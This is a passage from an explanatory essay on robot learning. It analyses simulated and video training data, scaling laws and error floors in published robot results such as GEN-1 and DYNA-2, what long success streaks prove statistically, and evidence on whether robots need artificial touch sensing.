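Even so, simulation has worked for some kinds of manipulation. The strongest example in *Physical AI* is InternData-A1, a set of 630,000 simulated demonstrations. A model pretrained on it performed as well as Physical Intelligence's π0, which has the same design but learned largely from real robots. This held even for long, dexterous tasks on real robots. On four tasks where the simulated setup closely matched the real one, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples worked as well as 200 real ones. Another model, GraspVLA, learned to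 grasp from a billion simulated images and could then pick up real objects without further training.

Adding simulated data to real data also helps. In one study of a robot arm and a humanoid, it improved real-world performance by an average of 38 percent.

Building the simulated scenes used to take experts a lot of time, but general-purpose AI models are starting to do it. In the 2026 project Agentic RSR, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned videos of a robot's workspace into simulated scenes and developed control programs in them. It solved 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those solutions also worked on the real robots.

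According to *Physical AI*, results like these are strongest where success depends mainly on geometry, as in grasping and placing objects. InternData-A1's success on dexterous tasks suggests that this limit isn't fixed. But for tasks that depend on friction or softness, simulated data are only as good as the measurements used to build the simulator. The sim-to-real gap is therefore partly a cost barrier, because someone has to take those measurements, and partly a method barrier, where physics engines lack a good model of the material.

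### Redoing the sum

One hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics announced that it had pretrained DYNA-2 on over a million hours of egocentric video, or about 1/900 of that total. A million hours is 114 years counted around the clock, as Goldberg counts, or about 170 years of waking experience, the figure the company gives. A year earlier, the largest robot dataset was about 1/100,000 of the total. If an hour of human video counts the same as an hour of robot data, companies narrowed the gap by a factor of more than 100 in a year.

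If only recordings with motor commands count, much less has changed. Xiaomi's 10,000 hours of robot data are slightly more than the one year of data that Goldberg reported in 2025. The Chinese retailer JD used over 8,000 hours of robot data alongside 53,000 hours of human video, according to topicqueue.

Neither way of counting is right, because the two kinds of hour contain different things. A better total would give each source a weight:

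H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here h is the number of hours from a source, and the weight w is how many hours of robot data one of those hours can replace. The weight depends on the task. EgoMimic gave a human-like robot and the human demonstrators the same sensors. Adding an hour of human recordings improved the policy more than adding an hour of robot data, so w was above 1. The InternData-A1 comparison implies that a simulated example was worth at least an eighth of a real one. For a task that depends on how hard the robot squeezes, ordinary video may have a weight close to 0, and a million hours of it would then add almost nothing.

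The number of hours is an even weaker measure of progress when the data is simulated. The 6,500 hours in the table came from NVIDIA's work on a humanoid model. With about 170 times as much computing power, the company could generate 877 million hours in a year, but nobody would consider the problem solved.

The 877 million is also doubtful as a target. It is based on what language models used, and no one has shown that robots need the same amount. Goldberg told The Robot Report that they will probably need more, because physical skill is more complex. But vision-language-action models are pretrained on text and images, so they don't have to learn what a cup is from robot data.

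### What a one-year-old has to go on

Moravec originally compared computers with a one-year-old. A baby who is awake ten hours a day has about 3,650 waking hours by its first birthday, less than half of the robot data that Goldberg counted and about 1/270 of Dyna's video. In that time, the baby learns to recognize faces, crawl, pick up small pieces of food and perhaps take a few steps.

Robots' slower learning doesn't necessarily mean they have the wrong learning method, because babies don't start from nothing. Evolution has supplied their bodies, reflexes and ways of learning, and pretraining may play a similar role for robots. If so, a baby's first year should be compared with the hour or ten minutes of robot data that a pretrained model needs, and robots no longer look so slow. However, babies and robots are learning different things. Robots can learn to fold a box, which no baby can do,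 but they don't learn everything a baby does.

Driving is too recent a skill for evolution to have prepared anyone for it, and many US states require a teenager to practice for about 50 hours before getting a license. By then, though, a 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours and already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. Xiaomi's pretraining set is slightly longer than those 90,000 hours, but its robots are far less capable than a 17-year-old, so the number of hours can't fully explain the difference.

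Even if babies have a better learning method, that wouldn't prove that robots face a method barrier in the sense used here. A method that needs a thousand times as much data may still work, at a proportionally higher cost. The comparison would point to a method barrier only if babies get some kind of information that the recordings lack. In one respect they do, because a baby spends much of its first year dropping things, squeezing them and putting them in its mouth, and feels the result each time. Even a million hours of recordings of other people cooking would not include the results of the robot's own actions, including its mistakes.

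## What each further unit of data buys

A million hours of recordings are only useful if robots keep improving as the hours add up. Researchers describe the rate of improvement with a scaling law, usually in this form:

error = E + B / D^β

This is the formula from the matchbox example, written with the letters researchers use more often: D for the amount of data, B for the starting level, β for how fast the error falls, and E for the floor.

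A high error floor E would mean a method barrier. A low E with a small exponent β would mean a cost barrier, because halving the error above the floor takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. That is 4 times as much if β is 0.5, and about 1,000 times as much if β is 0.1.

The long tail is one reason β can be small. Suppose again that the kth most common difficulty occurs in a share of attempts proportional to 1/k^s, and that a robot can handle any difficulty it has met before. After N attempts, it has met roughly the N^(1/s) most common ones. The rest cause failures at a rate proportional to 1/N^((s − 1)/s), so β is (s − 1)/s. This is 0.5 if s is 2, but only 0.09 if s is 1.1, in which case halving the failure rate takes about 2,000 times as much data.

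### Repetitive data can look like a floor

Scaling laws are easiest to interpret when each new example is an independent sample of the situations the model will later face. Text by millions of different authors comes fairly close to this, but robot recordings often don't, because neighboring video frames are nearly identical and operators repeat the same few tasks.

Statisticians have a formula for the same problem in surveys that interview several people per household:

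D_eff = D / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of recordings from each kitchen, ρ is the correlation between two recordings from the same kitchen, and D_eff is the number of independent recordings that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 recordings from one kitchen are about as informative as 10 independent ones, and more recordings from that kitchen will never raise D_eff above 10. If the 1,000 recordings come from 100 kitchens, D_eff is about 526. The formula is exact only for estimating an average, so it is a rough guide to training a network. But it shows how a team could see its error stop falling and wrongly conclude that it had reached a method barrier, when it needed recordings from more kitchens.

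Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, found that diverse data worked better than the same number of hours of repetitive data. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Combining two collections from one supplier produced a higher prediction error than either collection alone, although the combination did better on another measure. According to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, only a fraction of teleoperation data ends up useful for training.

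Covering varied conditions takes a lot of data because, as Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Teach and Grow*, the variations in object positions, camera angles, clutter, materials and robot bodies multiply. Ten variants of each would make 100,000 combinations. They propose measuring D as "effective reusable experience", which counts only what a robot has verified and can apply in a new scene. Their law has the same form as the one above, including the floor, but they present it as a hypothesis.

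Most published curves show prediction error, which is the difference between the movement a policy proposes and the one a person made in a recording the policy hasn't seen. Researchers can measure this without running a robot, but users care about how often the task fails. *EgoScale* (2026), an experiment with 20,854 hours of human video, found that prediction error was closely related to performance on real robots, but *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that it was not always a reliable guide.

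### GEN-0 and GEN-1

Generalist pretrained GEN-0, announced in November 2025, on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects. The company then trained the model further on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining lowered the prediction error on all 16. For handling clothes, the company fitted this law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error, and D_c and α are constants. The formula implies that unlimited data would bring the error to zero. Generalist assumed this when it chose the formula, and a minimum error well below the measured errors would not have shown up in the data. *EgoScale* instead fits a straight line to the error against the logarithm of the amount of data. That line would eventually drop below zero, so it can hold only over a limited range.

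More data can also seem to stop helping when the model is too small. The smallest version of GEN-0, with one billion parameters, stopped improving early, while versions with six and seven billion kept learning. Xu and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of a robot rolling a ball at a target, where more data made little difference until they enlarged the network. Generalist notes that language models have stalled in this way only at around a hundredth of the size, and sees this as reflecting Moravec's paradox, with physical skill demanding more computation than abstract reasoning. The comparison is loose, because the two kinds of model differ in much more than their subject matter.

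GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over 500,000 hours of pretraining data. Generalist reports average success rates of 19 percent for a model without pretraining, 64 percent for GEN-0 and 99 percent for GEN-1. These match the averages for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

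The first two columns test the effect of data better, because they compare the same model with and without pretraining. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the data nearly doubled, while failures fell from 36 percent to 1 percent. If the extra data alone had caused this, β would have to be almost 6, far above the other exponents reported for robots. Generalist also credits better pretraining methods, more computing power, learning from experience, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. So GEN-1 shows that robots can learn these tasks, but not how much of the improvement came from data.

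Not every task reached 99 percent, and Generalist says some jobs would need even higher reliability or speed. It also warns that the model's ability to improvise can be a liability when a robot does something its user doesn't want.

### What 200 boxes in a row prove

Generalist's videos show GEN-1 folding 200 boxes in a row without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the run:

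p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

At 95 percent confidence, the failure rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent after 200 boxes in a row without a failure, 3 percent after 100 phones, and 3.4 percent after 86 T-shirts. A robot would need 299 successes in a row to demonstrate 99 percent reliability, and about 3,000 to demonstrate 99.9 percent. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate for that task below 0.17 percent.

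These limits assume that the company didn't pick its best run. A robot that fails on 1 percent of boxes will get through 200 without a failure on about one try in seven. The limits also apply only to conditions like those in the video, so a long run at one table is weak evidence of how the robot would handle a different table or a damp box.

The measured gain also depends on how success is defined. Dyna Robotics reports that its models DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 both completed their tasks 99.9 percent of the time, but DYNA-2's work met customers' quality standards 1.55 times as often as DYNA-1's.

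Even a true 99 percent success rate may not be enough for a longer job. A robot that succeeds at each of 20 steps 99 percent of the time will complete all of them only about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). To finish the whole job 99 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.95 percent of the time, failing one-twentieth as often. With a β of 0.5 and no floor, that would take 400 times as much data.

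If the robot notices nine out of ten failures and can retry the step once, its success rate for the whole job rises from 82 to about 98 percent, even though it is no better at performing each step the first time. Retrying helps after a mistake the robot can undo, such as dropping a sock, but not after one it can't, such as breaking a glass.

### A thousand times as much video

The longest data curve comes from DYNA-2. Dyna pretrained versions of it on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of human video. Each set included the smaller ones and kept the same mix of sources, so better footage in the larger sets can't explain the differences. Dyna measured prediction error on human video and on recordings from robots, which the model had never seen. It then gave each version up to ten hours of robot data per task and scored it on 14 tasks. The company's technical report gives these results:

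| Hours of video | Error, human video | Error, robot recordings | Average score, 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% |

For human video, the report fits the law

error = 0.0691 / D^0.0184

A thousandfold increase in data cuts the error by only about 12 percent, since 1,000^0.0184 is about 1.14. Halving the error would take about 2 × 10^16 times as much data, which looks like a cost barrier on any budget.

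However, the tiny exponent may be misleading. People do different things in the same situation. A cook might reach for the salt or the pepper, and no amount of video will let a model always predict which. Some prediction error will therefore remain however skilled the model becomes, but Dyna's formula has no floor for it. A curve with a floor of 0.050 and a β of 0.16 fits the four points at least as well. On that curve, the error above the floor has already fallen by two-thirds. After another thousandfold increase in data, Dyna's curve would reach 0.047 and the alternative 0.051. Four points are too few to show which curve is right, or to establish the company's claim that performance improves without plateaus.

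Task success can rise much faster than average error falls, because most moments in a recording hardly affect whether the task succeeds. Suppose the key meets the lock in only 1 percent of the recording. If the error in those moments falls by 90 percent, the average over the whole recording falls by less than 1 percent. Dyna's other measurements are consistent with this, since the share of predicted movements very close to the person's rose by 51 percent over the same range of data.

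Each attempt also counts only as a success or a failure. If the key has to be within a millimeter of the right position, reducing a miss from ten millimeters to two doesn't change the score, but one more improvement may make the task work. This scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the typical miss shrank by only about 6 percent. The reported error fell by 12 percent, but it is an average of squared distances. The robot must have improved much more than 6 percent at the moments that decide success, or learned more from the same robot demonstrations.

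The jump from 0 to 90 percent may also be smaller than it looks. The scores for this task are multiples of ten, so they may come from only ten attempts. A true success rate as high as 26 percent could plausibly produce no successes in ten attempts, and a rate as low as 61 percent could produce nine. A rise from 26 to 61 percent would still be a large improvement.

This one task rose from 0 to 90 percent, which accounts for 6.4 of the 8 points in the last rise of the 14-task average if all tasks count equally. The average for the other 13 went from about 48 to 50 percent with ten times as much video. On five of the 14 tasks, the largest dataset did not give the best score. topicqueue points out that many news reports presented a rise from 20 percent to 80–90 percent as the main result, which also came from a single task. Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests itself, but 27 of the 39 tasks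 behind the robot recordings come from a public dataset, so others could check part of the result.

The retailer JD has reported that its scores were still rising at 53,000 hours of human video, though its experiment covered only a tenfold range of data, compared with Dyna Robotics' thousandfold range. Dyna is aiming for 10 million hours next. If its average score keeps rising by about 11 points for each tenfold increase in data, the score should reach around 64 percent at that point.

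Another of Dyna's experiments suggests that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. The company added 50,000 hours of unlabeled video to 50,000 hours with hand movements labeled. From the unlabeled video, the model learned only to predict what would happen next. Doubling the hours in this way cut its error on robot recordings by 65 percent, from 0.340 to 0.120, though its error on human video rose slightly. The main experiment increased the hours a thousandfold and cut the error by 35 percent, although it used a different training mix and started from a lower error. An exponent therefore describes a particular way of training, and a better method can change it. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* similarly found that imitation learning and world models follow the same kinds of power law as language, but with constants that depend heavily on the task, the network's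 design and how the data are encoded.

### The price of precision

Some tasks require a robot to be more exact rather than more versatile. Xu and colleagues simulated three such tasks, in which a robot arm had to insert a square peg into a hole, stack one slender block on another, or roll a ball through a target area. They varied how much room for error each task allowed and trained over 100 policies on different numbers of demonstrations.

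Tasks with less clearance gained less from additional data. With 10 millimeters of clearance around the peg, failures fell with an exponent of 0.72, so halving them took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 5 millimeters, the exponent was 0.35, and halving failures took 7 times as many. At 4 millimeters, the exponent was 0.19, and halving failures took 38 times as many. At that exponent, reducing failures to one-twentieth, as in the 20-step job, would take about 7 million times as much data.

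The team then fitted a law for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a given success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the clearance, and m and n are constants. As P approaches c, the fraction and the data needed both grow without limit. No amount of data would achieve a clearance of c or less. For inserting the peg half the time, m is 8.59 and c is 2.35 millimeters. The logarithms must be natural, because other common bases would give impossible failure rates.

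Xu and colleagues also give a separate failure curve for each clearance, and these can be used to check the law. At 50 percent success, a simple power law fits the data needs implied by those curves well. In this version, the demonstrations required grow roughly with the cube of the precision, and there is no limit c. The two laws agree about the first step below but then diverge:

| Tightening the clearance | Extra data, law with a limit | Extra data, power law |
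|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 5 mm | 8 times | 8 times |
| From 5 to 4 mm | 7 times | 2 times |
| From 4 to 3 mm (not tested) | 3,000 times | 2.4 times |

The figure of 3,000 is an extrapolation, since the team tested nothing tighter than 4 millimeters. At 90 percent success, the law with a limit fits the curves much better than the power law. But reaching 90 percent at 4 millimeters would take far more demonstrations than the simulations used, so that evidence also depends on extrapolation. The experiments show convincingly that greater precision requires many more demonstrations, but they don't establish a point beyond which data stop helping.

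The most useful result is that c moves when the setup changes. The team repeated the peg task with one thing altered at a time:

| Setup | Limit c |
|---|---|
| Original: two cameras, cautious demonstrations, varied scenes | 2.35 mm |
| Without the camera on the robot's wrist | 3.85 mm |
| With more direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| With less varied scenes | 1.00 mm |

If the fitted law is right, a robot without a wrist camera could never learn to insert a peg with 3 millimeters of clearance, however many demonstrations it had. Adding the camera, a cheap sensor, would make the task learnable with a very large number of demonstrations, so the remaining barrier would be the cost of collecting them.

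The result with direct demonstrations is more surprising, because the policy learned better from a less reliable program. The original program paused at the hole and corrected the peg's alignment twice. With 5 millimeters of clearance, it succeeded about 98 percent of the time. The more direct program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, and the team kept only the successes. During the original program's corrections, the camera images looked much alike, but the right next move was sometimes to correct again and sometimes to push. The policy had no memory of earlier steps, so it couldn't tell which was right. Giving it a memory might also have helped, in line with Brooks's idea of a plan adjusted by sensing.

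The limit also fell when the scenes were less varied. More data should help a robot deal with variety, so c probably doesn't depend only on the robot's sensors and training method. Part of the apparent limit may be due to a shortage of data.

These results all come from simulation, with policies that only copied demonstrations, and each data point comes from a single training run. The clearances were loose compared with the 0.1-millimeter plug in the earlier simulator example. Engineers have long achieved high precision with hand-written controllers that need no demonstrations, so the limit applies to this way of learning rather than to robots in general.

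### Whether practice changes the curve

Compounding errors in imitation learning get much worse as tasks get longer. Suppose a policy goes wrong with probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers, so a mistake spoils every remaining step. As long as mistakes are rare, the expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2, which quadruples when the length of the task doubles. If ε is one in 1,000 and the task has 100 steps, about 5 steps are spoiled on average.

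If the robot can recover from a mistake in u steps, the expected loss is only about εTu, or 0.3 steps in the same example with u equal to 3. *Physical AI* describes a proof that imitation errors can grow with the square of the task's length, while DAgger, in which an expert labels situations the robot has got itself into, can limit them to growing in proportion to the length. The benefit depends on mistakes being recoverable. People find it hard to say what a robot should have done when they weren't controlling it, so some teams have an operator take over when the policy goes wrong and train on the correction.

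Practice can also help a robot outperform the people who taught it. Generalist's GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. The company says GEN-1 can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task, and attributes this partly to learning from experience.

A robot can learn more from each real attempt if it also trains on generated ones. In a method called VLAW, recordings of the robot's own attempts improve a world model, which then generates further attempts for the policy to learn from. According to *Physical AI*, this raised the success rate on a real robot by 39.2 percentage points over the pretrained policy. It also did 11.6 percent better than training only on the successful real attempts, so the generated attempts helped.

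Training a robot also requires feedback on how well it is doing. People usually have to score attempts or judge progress by hand, which is slow. RynnValue, a model described by topicqueue, instead learns to estimate how much time is left until a task is finished. A computer can calculate the training targets from the timestamps of existing recordings. Using the model as a guide during practice raised a real robot's success rate from 52.5 to 72.5 percent.

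Nie and colleagues let a robot accumulate experience without changing its network. An AI agent running GPT-6 Astra turns a few demonstrations into reusable skills, checks the result of each one, and stores failures and repairs for later tasks. The agent succeeded 99.9 percent of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks, and 92.4 percent when the team altered the conditions. If this works as well on physical robots, one good repair could help with many later tasks without retraining.

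Practice becomes less efficient as a robot improves, because it has fewer failures to learn from. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts needs about 100,000 attempts to fail 100 times. At one attempt a minute, a single robot working day and night would take about ten weeks. A thousand robots sharing their data could do it in under two hours, so companies that already have many robots at work have an advantage.

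Xu and colleagues leave open how their law would change if robots learned from practice. Practice could lower the floor in some cases, even without new sensors. A person taking a match from a box can feel whether they are holding one or two, so they don't need to stop and look. A robot that can't feel the difference might learn through practice to lift its fingers toward the camera and check.

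## Whether robots need a sense of touch they do not yet have

A robot that has to check every grasp with a camera will be slow. Brooks thinks robots will need a human-like sense of touch to become dexterous, and no amount of ordinary video will make up for the lack of it.

### What the hand senses

About 17,000 nerve fibers carry signals of light touch from the hairless skin of each hand. *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020) reports that a single fiber of the most common type connects to around 40 receptors, though Brooks describes the fibers themselves as receptors. Fast-adapting fibers respond only while the skin is moving, whereas slowly adapting ones also respond to steady pressure. Both kinds include type I fibers, which end near the surface and each cover a patch of skin about four millimeters across, and type II fibers, which lie deeper and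 cover a wider area.

| Fiber | Share | Number per cm² of fingertip | What it responds to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting I | 43% | 141 | Slip and light movement, at 5–50 vibrations a second |
| Slowly adapting I | 25% | 70 | Pressure, edges and shape |
| Slowly adapting II | 19% | 12 | Stretching of the skin and the direction of a force |
| Fast-adapting II | 13% | 25 | Fast vibration, at 200–300 a second |

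The shares and densities come from Corniani and Saal, the vibration ranges from *Surface strain measurements of fingertip skin under shearing*, and most of the other roles from *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans*.

When an object starts to slip, small patches of skin at the edge of the contact usually lose their hold first, while the middle still sticks. Type I nerve fibers in the skin respond to these local slips, so a person can tighten their grip before the object visibly moves. Other sensors measure the length of each muscle and the tension in each tendon. They let people tell roughly how far their fingers are bent and how hard they are pushing, even with their eyes closed.

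The number of touch fibers in a hand doesn't look out of reach for engineers. Each optic nerve has around a million fibers, nearly 60 times as many. People also lose 5 to 8 percent of their touch fibers each decade after their twenties, so a 75-year-old has perhaps two-thirds to three-quarters of the original number, but can usually still strike a match.

### Lighting a match with numb fingertips

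Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden, filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took seven seconds. She tried again after an anesthetic had numbed her fingertips. She failed several times to get a match out of the box, and couldn't pick up one that had fallen on the table. After straightening the matches, she got hold of one, fumbled to turn it the right way round, and lit it. According to Brooks, the second attempt took four times as long.

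The films show only one person, so they can't establish how large the effect usually is. She also had a lifetime of practice with feeling in her fingertips and very little without it. *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits* reports that numbing also reduces the maximum force of a grip, even in fingers that were not injected. But she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, which is more than most robots can sense.

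*Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes* (Ung, Magnotti and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 11 people moved metal pegs 6 millimeters thick between a tray and a set of 6.5-millimeter holes. A surgeon numbed the thumb, index finger and middle finger of one hand. Everyone still completed the task, but they took longer and pressed with different forces. Six of them also received saline injections, which had no such effect. The participants showed no clear sign of learning to cope over hundreds of repetitions.

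Numbing people's fingers also changed how they used their eyes. Before the injections, their gaze ran about 0.16 seconds ahead of the hand as they placed the pegs. Afterward, this lead fell to 0.07 seconds, and they watched the hand closely even when it was empty. Vision replaced some of what touch had provided, but it left people less free to look ahead. A robot could avoid that problem by watching its fingers with one camera and looking ahead with another, but neither camera would show the point of contact if the fingers covered it.

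### Whether a robot needs what a person uses

Brooks argues that people rely on touch and force to handle objects skillfully and that video of their hands records neither, so a robot trained only on such video won't acquire the skill. The weak step is his assumption that a network can't infer touch from its visible effects, such as the dent a finger makes in a sponge.

In *TouchScale*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 500 hours of people handling things in pressure-sensing gloves, then trained a network to predict from video where the hands were touching something. On recordings from a type of glove not used in training, the overlap between predicted and actual contact was 0.38, where 1 would be perfect. A network trained on an older 16-hour dataset scored 0.13. So video contains information about touch, but this network had to be trained on touch recordings to extract it, and it still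 missed a lot. Some of the error may come from differences between the gloves.

A reader of Brooks's essay pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity, as seen in videos, is very different from other people's. He added that he can reach into a pocket of his bag that he can't see into, recognize the objects by feel and pull out the one he wants, which he thinks nobody could do without touch.

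People born without fine touch may still be able to feel pressure. *Innocuous pressure sensation requires A-type afferents but not functional ΡΙΕΖΟ2 channels* describes seven people who lack fine touch because of a rare genetic condition. They couldn't distinguish two points 20 millimeters apart from one, but they detected small changes in pressure on the leg as well as people without the condition.

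The bag is a good counterexample to the claim that robots with ordinary cameras could do everything people do. The example is weaker if the robot can tip out the bag or look inside with a small camera in its fingers, and Brooks himself expects future robots to have "eyes in their hands". Robots that can feel also struggle to work by touch alone. *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026) analyzes 100 real-world attempts at grasping without vision, of which 73 failed.

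A robot can also estimate force from the current in its motors, but friction in the gears hides small forces. If the friction equals half a newton at the fingertip, the current won't reveal a touch of a tenth of a newton. Nor can one motor's current show where on the finger the contact is. When a reader raised the option of using motor current, Brooks answered that some of the sensing has to be in the skin.

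Robots without touch have done things that seemed to require it, including most of the household tasks on Holson's first list and DYNA-2's key turning. These results count against the strongest reading of Brooks's claim, but they don't show whether touch would have prevented the robots' many failures.

### How artificial skin works

Some tactile sensors, such as the GelSight Mini, have a small camera behind a soft gel pad. Lamps light the gel from inside, and the camera records how the gel dents when something presses on it. Many of these pads also have dots that shift when an object pulls sideways, which shows the direction of the force.

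Other sensors work like a skin. A magnetic skin is a layer of soft rubber containing magnetic particles, above a chip that measures magnetic fields. Squashing or stretching the rubber moves the particles, which changes the chip's reading. A capacitive skin has two conducting layers with a soft insulator between them. Pressure pushes the layers closer together, so they can store more charge. In a resistive skin, pressure changes how easily current flows through the material.

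Camera-based sensors can record finer detail than a fingertip. A 640 × 480 camera looking at a patch two centimeters wide has 32 pixels per millimeter. In the fingertip, neighboring fibers of the two most common types are 0.8 to 1 millimeter apart, according to *Skin and Mechanoreceptor Contribution to Tactile Input for Perception*. Sensors that cover a whole hand are coarser. Li and colleagues' gloves have 880 sensing points each, with a resolution of just under two millimeters. The gloves used in *Spark-0* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) have 460, but bending the fingers creates false readings at 140 of them, leaving 320.

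Speed is a bigger weakness. Chen and colleagues' gloves take 60 readings a second. A sensor needs at least two readings per vibration, so these gloves can't capture more than 30 vibrations a second, while the fingertip responds to 200 or 300. Li and colleagues' gloves measure only pressure straight into the skin. Slip also depends on the force along the surface, as with the glass of water, so these gloves can't show how close a grip is to failing.

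Faster skins exist, and some are cheap. ReSkin, a magnetic skin that Meta announced in 2021, takes up to 400 readings a second, costs under $6 each in batches of 100 and lasts for more than 50,000 contacts. But a robot that touches something every five seconds makes 50,000 contacts in about three days of continuous work, and its skin doesn't grow back as human skin does. Durability is a more serious problem than price, because an owner could replace a $6 patch twice a week, and even camera-based sensors, which typically cost hundreds of dollars, are cheap compared with a $20,000 two-armed rig.

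### The same task with and without touch

Several teams have compared similar policies with and without touch. *RealDexUMI* (2026) tested a robot hand on eight tasks and found that removing touch mattered most for inserting plugs and picking up tea. *Dex-X* (2026) had a hand pick up a cube. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GelSight sensors on a robot that sorted balls, inserted a USB plug, wiped a board and moved chips. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's general-purpose model control a simulated robot inserting a tube into a hole.

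| Test | Attempts per version | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RealDexUMI*, eight real tasks | 160 | 70% | 89% |
| Yang and colleagues, four real tasks | 80 | 50% | 76% |
| *Dex-X*, picking up a real cube | 30 | 37% | 93% |
| Wang and colleagues, simulated insertion | 100 | 31% | 99% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the researchers picked tasks in which they expected touch to matter. *Evo-DexBench* (2026) tested a broader set of 30 tasks, and touch helped with most, but not all, of them. Vision also mattered. In the cube test, a robot with touch but no vision succeeded in only 14 of 30 attempts.

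Robots most obviously need touch where cameras do badly, as with the clear glass in the earlier example. *TransDex* (2026) tested a robot on transparent objects. Without touch, the robot's policy failed to grasp the object in a pouring task. When rotating a glass cup, it started turning before the fingers made contact.

Adding touch sensors to a robot doesn't guarantee that it will perform better. In *FTP-1*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared policies on real robots at jobs such as twisting off a cap and wiping a dish. A policy without touch succeeded about 45 percent of the time. Two policies that received touch readings but had no large-scale touch pretraining did slightly worse, at 36 and 42 percent. A fourth policy, which the team had pretrained on about 3,000 hours of recordings with touch, reached 62.5 percent. Some of the team work for Sharpa, which makes robot hands with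 touch sensors, but the two lowest scores go against the company's commercial interest.

Touch can also help a robot that has no touch sensors. Yang and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy with both cameras and touch, then a "student" that received only the camera images. In simplified form, training adjusted the student to reduce

loss = ‖v_S − v_T‖² + 0.01 ‖h_S − h_T‖² + ‖v_S − v_D‖²

Here v_S and v_T are the movements output by the student and teacher networks, v_D is the movement in a human demonstration, and h_S and h_T are the two networks' internal signals. The student learned to move as if it had a sense of touch. It succeeded in 72.5 percent of attempts, compared with 50 percent for ordinary camera-only training and 76 percent for the teacher.

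So the images must have contained clues about contact that ordinary training had failed to use. This supports the companies that rely on cameras, though someone still had to collect touch data for the teacher. The method also can't help where the images look identical, as in the matchbox example. In the ball-sorting task, the student succeeded 80 percent of the time and the teacher 100 percent. Both succeeded only 25 percent of the time with the USB plug, so touch alone did not solve that task.

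GPT-6 Astra's result is surprising because the model used touch without any extra robot training. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a review, observes that models pretrained on images and text from the internet have "little notion" of touch. Astra worked from notes it had written after studying 40 demonstrations of the task, along with sample touch images. Without touch, it kept pressing the tube down, backing off and trying again in much the same way, whereas with touch it tilted and shifted the tube until it went in. General reasoning may therefore replace some of the missing touch data, at least for slow tasks. A simulator can be paused while a large model computes its next move, but a robot has to react immediately when a glass slips.

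None of these comparisons trained the camera-only policy on close to a million hours of video. They show that touch helps at the current training scale, but a much larger video model might need it less.

### Why simple grippers are still common

Touch sensors are most useful on a hand that can respond to what they detect. The usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. The German manufacturer Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers robust, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work.

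The three requirements conflict. If a finger is eight centimeters long, pushing with 20 newtons at its tip takes a torque of 1.6 newton-meters at the knuckle. A motor small enough to fit in the hand needs a lot of gearing to produce that, and gears add friction and wear. A warehouse gripper that closes every five seconds for 16 hours a day does so about four million times a year. Extra joints also mean more parts that can break. If each motor has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, a hand with 20 motors has an 18 percent chance that at least one will fail.

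A jointed hand is also harder to control. Chen and colleagues used a robot with two hands of 20 joints each, so its policy must constantly choose 40 joint angles as well as the position and orientation of both wrists. A pair of grippers would need two numbers instead of the 40. On five real tasks, the team's best policy succeeded 52 percent of the time, and no policy put test tubes into all three slots of a rack.

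Many businesses can avoid the need for touch. For example, Brooks notes that shippers have moved toward soft packages partly because suction cups grab them easily. Homes are harder to redesign around a robot. But a gripper can have touch sensors too, and putting them on two fingers is much easier than building a durable hand with five.

### A part to buy or an archive to build

Li and colleagues list ten earlier datasets of human touch, and the largest with a stated length has 37 hours. Touch data grew quickly in 2026, when Yuan and colleagues pooled about 3,000 hours from people and robots, Chen and colleagues recorded 1,000, and Li and colleagues recorded 500. Together, these equal about 1/220 of the more than one million hours of ordinary video that Dyna alone has.

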